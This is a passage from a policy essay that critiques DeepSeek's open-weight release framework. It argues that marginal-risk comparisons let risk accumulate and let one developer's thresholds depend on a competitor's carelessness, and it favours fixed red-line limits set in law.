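A more serious problem is that small additions to risk accumulate. Suppose existing open models give attackers a 2% chance each year of causing some disaster, and a new release would raise it to 2.1%. Ten such releases would raise it to 3%, without any developer having made an obviously bad decision. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar warning when they compared gpt-oss with other open models. DeepSeek's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one.

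The comparison can also make one developer's standard depend on another's carelessness. If DeepSeek puts a model in L2 for biology and a competitor publishes a stronger one a month later without testing it, DeepSeek's model falls into L1. It then needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before. If the competitor's model was already well over a red line, DeepSeek's could be over it too. The "usual safety assessment" might catch this, but the policy would no longer automatically require its stricter checks.

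DeepSeek argues that open weights help researchers, businesses and people who defend computer systems. If a new model adds little risk because a better one is already available, it probably adds little benefit for many of those users too. The remaining benefits, such as lower prices or the ability to run on cheaper chips, may also make the model more useful to an attacker.

A fixed limit would avoid these problems. A developer could decide, for example, never to publish a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, whatever others have released. DeepSeek's red lines are a step toward such a limit, and the company could improve its policy by applying them at L1 too. But if only one company kept to the limit, it would lose users while a competitor's model still posed the danger. That is a good reason to put the limit into law, preferably in every country where developers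 publish leading models.
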